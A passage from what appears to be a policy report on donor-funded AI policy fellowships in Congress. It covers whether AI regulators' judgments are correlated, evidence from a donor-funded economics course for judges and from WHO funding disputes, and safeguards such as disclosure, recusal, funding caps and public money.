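So Burns lost the job partly because of a background close to the donors' circle. The case has more to do with Anthropic than with philanthropy, but it suggests that the pipeline's alumni are unlikely to run the American body under this administration, even if some still work there.

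### Do the three bodies agree?

Recent name changes are a useful test of whether a shared funder can make regulators think alike. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that the centre would instead evaluate and enhance American innovation.

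Both governments dropped the word "safety" within four months of each other, so their decisions were correlated. But the pipeline is unlikely to be the cause, since its donors had spent a decade promoting that word. Political pressure to favour growth and national security is a better explanation, and such pressure can make regulators act alike regardless of who trained them.

The American institute's mission changed less than its name. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, described the new centre as continuing the institute's core mission. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and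 chemical weapons". Two of the three are long-standing priorities of the donors, though a security official unfamiliar with effective altruism could easily have written the same list.

NIST also wants the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to secure American dominance of international standards. The EU AI Office enforces European regulation of American technology, so the two bodies have partly opposed jobs. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration rescinded the Biden rule on chip exports, a subject on which Buchanan had been influential. If a shared funder ever aligned these governments' policies, it did not keep them aligned after an election.

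The American body has also become less useful as a second opinion. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a plan, first reported by The Information, to move three of its senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that the administration will soften or bury the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

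By the same arithmetic, three regulators at r = 0.3 are worth about 1.9 independent views. If one stops publishing, the other two are worth about 1.5, the same drop as if the correlation among all three had risen from 0.3 to nearly 0.5. For a minister in another country, the American centre's silence this year may matter more than a modest amount of shared training.

The staff's shared background probably matters less than the shared tests. According to Berger, the American and British governments both use some of the model tests that Open Philanthropy paid for. If one of those tests missed a dangerous ability, both governments could miss it, even if their staff had nothing in common. This is the most plausible way for a single funder to cause the same error in several agencies, and political appointees would be unlikely to notice. A shared source is also most valuable here, since an agency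 with no test at all would do worse. Each agency could address the problem by writing some tests of its own, but that is difficult on a budget of $10 million.

### What a donor-funded course did to judges

The best evidence that training can move many officials in the same direction comes from American courts. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges gave sitting judges an intensive two-week course in economics. Pro-business foundations and corporations provided much of the funding. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended.

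Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, matched the attendance records with about 200,000 appeal decisions and a million criminal sentences. They compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with how decisions changed over the same period among colleagues who attended at other times. The organisers admitted judges in order of application and for years had more applicants than places, so the exact year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts assign cases largely at random, so judges who had taken the course heard much the same cases as those who had not.

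After the course, judges were 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges were about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and they gave sentences about 20% longer. Imprisonment rose by 8 points for crimes unrelated to drugs but only 4 points for drug crimes, and the smaller increase could easily be chance. According to a former director of the programme, Milton Friedman always began his lectures with the case for legalising recreational drugs. The judges seem to have picked up specific opinions along with the economics.

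The findings have weaknesses. In some versions of the analysis, Ash and colleagues found signs that some judges were already moving against the agencies before they attended the course. The result on agencies also disappears if the analysis gives equal weight to each case rather than to each judge's year. The design mainly captures the first few years after the course, and the effect on the economic language in judges' opinions faded over time. Ash and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that the course accounts for about a tenth of the rise in conservative voting on the appeal courts between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

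The study measures a shift that trained judges had in common, which is the constant bias missing from the formula for m. It does not measure r. Such a shift can grow when officials decide as a group. Suppose three appeal judges vote independently, each going against an agency 40% of the time. A majority then goes against the agency in 35% of cases. If a course raises each judge's figure to 56.5%, the majority figure rises to 60%, a change of 16.5 points for each judge and about 25 for the panel. Adding more trained judges would increase the panel's shift, up to a point.

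The course also resembled the AI fellowships in ways that should worry the fellowships' defenders. Judges appointed by both parties attended and praised it, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The organisers invited liberal economists such as Paul Samuelson, and the programme stayed within mainstream economics. The judges still moved in one direction on average. George Priest, a regular lecturer, said that Manne gave the liberal economists topics far from their expertise. An outsider checking whether a fellowship leans one way could learn more from who teaches the session on licensing than from the full list of speakers.

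The study cannot settle whether the judges' shift was an error, because it has no record of which decisions were correct. Whether a reader sees better judges or courts captured by business donors will depend on whether they think the agencies had been overreaching. The same problem would arise if fellows' offices became more worried about AI after ten weeks of classes.

The fellowships may have a smaller effect than the economics course had on judges. The judges decided cases themselves and held their posts for life, while a fellow advises a senator who can ignore her. The course also reached almost half of all federal judges, a much larger share than any fellowship has reached among the people who make AI policy. But Horizon chooses its fellows, whereas the course organisers did not choose which judges came, so any effect of Horizon's teaching would add to the views its fellows already had.

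### The malaria chief's complaint

The case closest to the original worry is in global health. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) describes a memo, made public that year, from Arata Kochi, the malaria chief of the World Health Organization (WHO), to the organization's head. Kochi complained about the Gates Foundation's growing dominance of malaria research. He called the money crucial but warned that it could have "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences". He wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with their funding linked to that of others in the group.

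The scientists therefore had an interest in protecting one another's work, and Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reports his concern that this made it hard to get an independent view of the science. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) adds that he feared lower-quality peer review and the loss of the WHO's role in making policy. In the formula's terms, he was arguing that r had become high among the expert reviewers. If three reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their three favourable reviews count as 1.5 independent ones.

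The Gates Foundation rejected Kochi's argument. Kochi also had a stake in the dispute, since as the WHO's malaria chief he stood to lose authority to a foundation that set the direction of malaria research. The accounts of his memo include no measurement of how often reviewers with Gates money made the same mistakes. A researcher could measure this by asking reviewers with and without Gates grants to assess the same papers, then checking which findings held up in later trials.

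Later work supports a narrower version of his complaint. BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* reports that the foundation supplied 9.5% of the WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023. The foundation gave the WHO $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, more than half of it for vaccine projects and polio. Subjects the WHO itself considered important received relatively little. A funder that supplies less than a tenth of an organisation's income can still strongly influence which subjects it studies.

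The WHO has tried to coordinate medical research since the 1970s. Weisz (2025), in *The World Health Organization and the Struggle to Coordinate Global Health Research*, attributes its difficulties to its own institutional weaknesses, the fragmentation of the field, and the arrival from the 1990s of much richer funders, including Gates and the World Bank. A weak public body is more likely to adopt a private funder's priorities, whether or not the funder wants it to. The American AI centre, with its small budget and acting head, is in a similar position, although it is currently under more pressure from the White House than from any foundation.

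### The data that would measure r

To measure r for AI regulators, a researcher would need their judgments on many questions whose answers later became clear. Before testing each new model, the American, British and European bodies could each write down a probability for each event on a list, such as the model completing a named hacking task without help, or outside researchers getting past its safeguards within a month. A body's error on each question would be its probability minus 1 if the event happened, or minus 0 if it did not. The researcher could then calculate the correlation between two bodies' errors across all the questions.

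The raw correlation between two regulators' forecast errors would overstate the effect of a common background, because an event that surprises everybody produces an error in every forecast. The researcher would need a comparison group of forecasters who know the technology but have no link to the pipeline, such as security specialists at insurance companies. If the regulators' errors matched each other much more closely than they matched the insurers', the cause could be a common background or shared access to secret information, so the forecasts should come from people who have seen the same material.

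Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between two bodies, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 85 questions. Three bodies that each assess several abilities of every major model could reach that number in a year or two. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780 questions, so a modest effect of the pipeline would probably go unnoticed for a long time.

Forecasts by individual staff would produce more data than forecasts by whole agencies. If 60 technical staff anonymously answered the same questions, there would be 1,770 pairs to compare. The researcher would also need a short career history for each person, including past employers, fellowships, courses and the funders of earlier research. She could then compare pairs who share a funder with pairs who do not, as *SynthAVE* compared judges from the same model family with judges from different ones. She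 should separate pairs who took the same course from pairs who only share a donor, since a course could create common errors even if a different donor paid for it.

Each body would also have to publish which tests it uses and who developed them. If two agencies make similar errors only on abilities they measure with the same test, the solution is a second test, and they would not need to change their recruitment.

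A cheaper study could start with models that more than one government has already assessed. The American centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, before it stopped publishing. If the British institute assessed the same model, the two sets of findings could be compared ability by ability, and later independent tests would show which findings were wrong. Comparing reports from before and after the April 2026 change of leadership in Washington would also show whether the centre's mistakes became less like the British institute's, but the later reports would have to be made public first.

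## Is it legitimate for private donors to staff public offices, and which safeguards would help?

People can object to a private donor paying a Senate fellow's salary even if the fellow gives excellent advice. According to the House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022), the commission behind the House's 1977 ban on private money for official work wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial funds. Fellowships are an exception to that separation.

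Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who wrote a book on philanthropy's place in a democracy, debated the wider question in Asterisk magazine's *What should we do about all this AI money?* on 9 July 2026. Neither mentioned fellows in Congress. They have been having this argument for about 15 years. Coefficient Giving helps to fund Asterisk, and Reich sat on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy separated from it.

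### Power or personal freedom?

Reich defines large philanthropy as the use of private assets to gain public influence. He sees it as a form of power that deserves scrutiny rather than automatic gratitude. He thinks it can earn a place in a democracy by funding long experiments that markets and elected governments won't risk, then asking a legislature to adopt the ones that work. Reich says that the more a donor tries to change policy or build the state's capacity, the greater the danger that she becomes a "plutocratic force". But he accepts projects that repair public institutions if voters or a legislature ultimately approve them.

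Berger came to philanthropy by asking what he personally owed other people, and at GiveWell he advised donors who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. He sees a billionaire's giving as the same activity on a larger scale, and he finds it "almost imperial" to demand a public justification for it. He also argues that some people have nobody to speak for them. The people who would benefit from a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections and have little money to attract drug companies. People who would live in homes that a city has not yet built can't vote in its council elections.

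Reich accepts that people express their values by giving, but he doesn't see why that entitles them to tax subsidies and perpetual institutions. Berger had partly conceded this, saying that a donor in the top tax bracket may get a subsidy approaching 2:1, while a donor who does not itemise deductions gets nothing. If the donor of a fellowship gives shares that have risen a lot in value, taxpayers are paying part of the fellow's salary, although they had no say in choosing her.

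Both men think philanthropy is good at long-term work and is much smaller than public budgets. Both want donors to spend faster, and Reich even recommends Coefficient Giving to newly rich AI employees who want to give effectively without hiring a large staff. They disagree about how bad donor-advised funds are, but that dispute concerns money sitting idle in the accounts. In Horizon's case the money reached the charity, and the problem is that outsiders cannot tell who gave it.

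### What each view implies for a Senate fellow

By Reich's standard, a donor-funded fellow is close to the dangerous end, because the donor is building state capacity inside the legislature. The Horizon fellowship could still qualify as an experiment in whether technologists improve the work of congressional offices. But nobody has measured the results against a comparison group, and Congress has not voted on whether to take over the cost. The AAAS fellowships have run on outside money since 1973, much longer than a pilot normally lasts.

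A defender can answer that an elected senator picks the fellow and can dismiss the fellow. This is real consent, much more than teachers or pupils usually get when a foundation reforms their schools. But the senator is consenting to free help, so she never has to persuade colleagues or voters that the job is worth public money, which is the test Reich has in mind.

Berger's argument from personal freedom works better for malaria vaccines than for fellows. Fellows draft letters and bills that go out under a senator's name, so the donor's vision of a better world gains an authority that voters gave to the senator. Small donors to TechCongress also help to put staff in public offices, which suggests that funding them is acceptable in itself, but only a large donor can decide alone whether the programme exists.

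Berger's argument about unrepresented people is stronger here, since neither future victims of an AI catastrophe nor foreigners who would suffer from it can vote in the United States. But that is a reason to pay for advocates, and Horizon presents its fellows as experts without a position. If a fellow's role is to speak for future generations, the office should know that she is an advocate. If she is a neutral expert, the defence has to rest on his more general point that governments and markets supply too few public goods. Technical knowledge in Congress is a plausible example, since every citizen benefits from it and no company has much reason to provide it impartially.

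### May a fellow work on her funder's subject?

Donor-funded staffing can be criticized as a conflict of interest without relying on a theory of philanthropy. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) said that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared Horizon to an imaginary foundation through which a pro-Israel lobby paid for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

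Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the organisation, its funders and its grantees were not motivated by money. That answers Stretton's point about gain but not his point about policy interests, because a donor with no financial stake in a bill can still care strongly about what it says.

Horizon's main reply is that host offices direct the fellows' work. This makes it less likely that a donor steers a fellow, but it also raises the concern behind the 1977 ban. According to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics, an outside group may send a senator research or draft bills, but an office breaks the ban when it directs and controls outsiders to add to its own resources. Close supervision therefore makes a fellowship look more like private money paying for official work, which is allowed only under the exception for educational programmes.

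Horizon also says that it rejects donors who appear to want to influence particular policy outcomes. In 2023 The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among Horizon's other supporters, and Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that its donors span the ideological spectrum. Horizon's screening policy would help exclude a donor who wants a clause in a bill, but not one who simply expects technically informed staff to take catastrophic risk more seriously, which is roughly why Open Philanthropy funded the programme.

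The best objection to Stretton is that an AI fellow whose donors care about AI could not work on AI, so the office would lose the expertise it wanted. POGO anticipated this objection in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, and it does not want to abolish fellowships. One of its examples shows how hard it is to separate a funder's influence from a fellow's own views. Robert Bartolo, an engineer paid by the professional society IEEE-USA, worked in Senator Bob Casey's office in 2014–15 on a bill for clean-vehicle refuelling stations along highways. IEEE-USA had recommended much the same policy. But Bartolo wrote that concern about climate change was one reason he applied, so he may well have pushed for the policy whoever paid him.

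The Senate already has much of the rule Stretton wants. Under the 2003 edition of its ethics manual, a fellow whose money comes mainly from one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. Where a foundation or similar body runs the programme, the committee considers all the original sources of the fellow's funding. Read literally, this would have been a serious problem for the 2022 class, which depended on one couple's money, but less of a problem for the AAAS cohort, which got only about 35% of its funds from AI companies. However, the committee decides case by case and can also consider the interests of minority funders.

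Tax law also limits private foundations such as Good Ventures. Under the IRS's *Indirect self-dealing*, a foundation may fund an organization that pays government officials if it does not control the organization, earmark money for a named official or have any agreement that lets it bring about an official's selection. Under the regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, the foundation also may not have a veto. The rule might not cover every placement, because an outside-funded fellow might not count as an official. It still gives foundations a good reason to keep their distance, though Skaggs suspected that such distance masked where the money came from.

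### The safeguards compared

Disclosure can address hidden influence by letting an office know when a donor with an interest in a bill paid for its adviser. Correlated views need a different remedy. If ten advisers share a mistake because they learned from the same people, the office can still get the same wrong advice from all of them, even if it knows everything about their funding.

| Safeguard | Effect on hidden influence | Effect on correlated views | Main cost |
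|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ultimate funders | Large | None | Some donors withdraw |
| Recusal | Moderate, once the office knows the funders | None | Offices lose expertise |
| Cap on one funder's share | Moderate | Small if donors share an adviser | Smaller programmes |
| Pooled fund | Can hide donors further | Harmful if one pool dominates | Fewer people choose |
| Endowment | Removes the threat of withdrawal | None | Very large gift, fixed outlook |
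| Public money | Large | Depends on who recruits and trains | Congress must pay |

### Disclosure

The Senate already has most of what it needs to disclose who funds its fellows. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025) is a public form on which the senator names the fellow's "sponsoring service or organization". It has no line for the donors behind the sponsor, although the committee's manual requires someone to identify them. Adding a line would take almost no work. The House keeps no such records, so it would have to start from nothing.

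More of the effort would go into getting offices to fill in the form. When POGO examined all 2,014 Senate reports on file in April 2016, about 27% did not give the source of the fellow's pay. Anyone wanting to read the reports had to visit an office in Washington during business hours. Some fellows placed through AAAS named AAAS as the payer, while others named the society that actually sponsored them. Among IEEE-USA's past Senate fellows, 76% had no paperwork on file. POGO recommended electronic filing in both chambers and asked the Senate committee to check on offices that had reported no fellows for years.

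Donor-advised funds are harder to handle because the fellowship would have to ask the sponsor or the donor for a name. The Niskanen Center (2026), a Washington think tank, does much of this voluntarily. It lists every funder with an active contribution of $10,000 or more, updates the list monthly and refuses money from anyone it cannot identify. But its donors may ask to appear as "Anonymous", and the list includes an anonymous gift of $500,000. A rule for fellowships would have to deny large donors this option, or the people whom voters most want to know about would use it.

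Some donors would stop giving if their names were published, even some with nothing to hide. Senior officials began attacking effective altruism by name in 2026, so a donor could reasonably fear political retaliation. As a compromise, the fellowship could publish each donor's share of its funding and give the names to the ethics committee in confidence. Similarly, Senate staff above a certain salary file a nonpublic form when they negotiate with a future employer, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026). Voters would learn less from this arrangement than from a public list, but the committee could still spot a conflict of interest.

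Making fellowships very burdensome could also push influence elsewhere. A donor who stopped paying for fellows could pay a think tank to send the same senator draft legislation, and the senator would not have to report it. Other channels are much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI developers and a few wealthy individuals to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, including some groups that hide their donors. That is about six times the total of all grants on Horizon's three-year list.

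### Recusal

Recusal works best when the funder has an identifiable stake. UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year from 2006. In 2015 Alexander led an effort to exempt the Energy Department's laboratories from a law meant to curb wasteful technology spending, and the exemption went into his subcommittee's funding bill. At the time, UT-Battelle was paying a fellow in his office $168,000 a year. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) did not show that the fellow worked on the exemption, but a recorded recusal would have settled the question.

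Without a record of what fellows worked on, outsiders cannot check an office's assurances. Sandia National Laboratories told POGO that its fellows never work on issues that affect the laboratories. But one fellow worked on a large energy bill that did affect them, and POGO could not tell whether she had avoided the relevant sections.

The Senate manual's advice on federal employees offers a workable model for AI fellows. A naval officer on a fellowship may work on matters of general interest to the Navy, but not on issues that could particularly benefit her or her position. Similarly, an AI fellow whose funder holds a large stake in Anthropic could advise on AI legislation in general but step aside from anything that treats Anthropic differently from its competitors. She could also step aside from bills that her funder is campaigning for. This rule is narrower than Stretton's and would let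 her do most of her job. It would not cover a donor who cares about the whole field, since every AI bill would interest that donor and none would stand out.

### Caps, pools and endowments

A cap limits how much of a programme's income can come from one funder. If no funder's share exceeds c, the concentration measure used earlier (the sum of squared shares) cannot exceed c either, because each squared share is at most c times the share and the shares add up to 1. A cap of 25% would therefore keep concentration at or below 0.25. Horizon's actual concentration could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.95.

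A 25% cap would make the programme smaller, because the largest donor could give only a third of what everybody else gives together. Horizon had no other donors in 2022, so the cap would have stopped it from opening. If the money from the donor-advised funds also turned out to come from Moskovitz and Tuna, the independent money on Horizon's list would come to about $0.76 million over three years. The couple could have added about $0.25 million, and the total would have paid for roughly five fellows at the first class's cost. A sensible cap would start after several years and tighten slowly. It would also have to treat all donors who follow one adviser's recommendation as a single funder, or a programme could comply by asking Coefficient Giving to find more clients.

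In a pooled fund, donors give to a common pot and the fund's staff choose the recipients. A fellow has no single patron, and one donor's change of mind, like Good Ventures' decision in 2024 to leave several fields, does less damage. Reich likes such intermediaries because they let donors spend quickly without building an institution. But one set of staff decides for every donor, which is a serious drawback when the money staffs public offices. Berger expects new AI donors to defer to existing organisations such as his "well under 50 percent" of the time, since the OpenAI Foundation controls about half the money and will make its own choices. That makes a single dominant pool less likely, although deference could be more common in AI policy than in philanthropy as a whole.

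AAAS has a better arrangement for this purpose. Many of its partner societies recruit, choose and pay their own fellows, and AAAS helps to place them, so the programme shares its administration but no single committee chooses every fellow.

An endowment is a large gift that pays for the programme out of its investment returns. If Horizon had one, nobody could threaten to cut off its funding, so its staff and fellows could criticise any donor freely. A class of 35 fellows at the first class's $191,000 each costs about $6.7 million a year. At a 5% payout, that requires roughly $134 million, nearly as much as the main grants to the whole pipeline since 2019. An endowment would also permanently fund a programme shaped by its founders' outlook and give Congress even less reason to take over. Reich is wary of perpetual foundations for similar reasons. A gift that the programme had to spend within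 ten years would protect it for long enough to prove its worth.

### Public money

Paying fellows from public funds removes the private donor. At Horizon's 2027 rates, salaries and benefits for 35 fellows would cost about $5.1 million a year, plus training. Zwetsloot has said that he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary, and that offices need permanent experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. Public funding would also satisfy Reich, since Congress would have judged the experiment and adopted it.

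The main drawback of public funding is that a majority that disliked the fellows' advice could abolish their posts, as Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Private fellowships are less vulnerable to this, which is an advantage when the subject is unpopular with the party in power.

Congress could also take over the funding gradually. A donor might pay for a fellow's first year and the host office for half of the second, so offices that call their fellows indispensable would have to give something up to keep them. Well-staffed committees could probably afford this. Less prominent members, for whom a fellow adds most, would be the first to drop out unless Congress created a separate fund for them.

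### What would make the views more independent?

None of the financial safeguards changes what fellows learn. By the earlier calculation, ten advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 2.7 independent advisers. That number would stay the same if Horizon published every donor's name, although a careful reader would then know to discount the advisers' agreement. It would also stay the same if public money paid the salaries but the same people chose the fellows and taught the same course.

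Separate programmes would help. Suppose five of the ten advisers came from one fellowship and five from another, and their views had a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups. The ten would be equivalent to about 4.5 independent views. With five unconnected fellowships of two, they would be equivalent to about 7.7. These are best cases, because all the advisers would still read much of the same research. The gain would disappear if the new fellowships hired their teachers from the old one.

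A donor who worried about correlated views could therefore pay for a rival fellowship and stay out of its design. The rival would need its own selection committee and teachers who disagree with Horizon's, including people who think present harms matter more and people who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated. Two programmes would cost more than one, and the second might train its fellows less well, at least at first. An office with room for only one fellow could alternate between the programmes each year.
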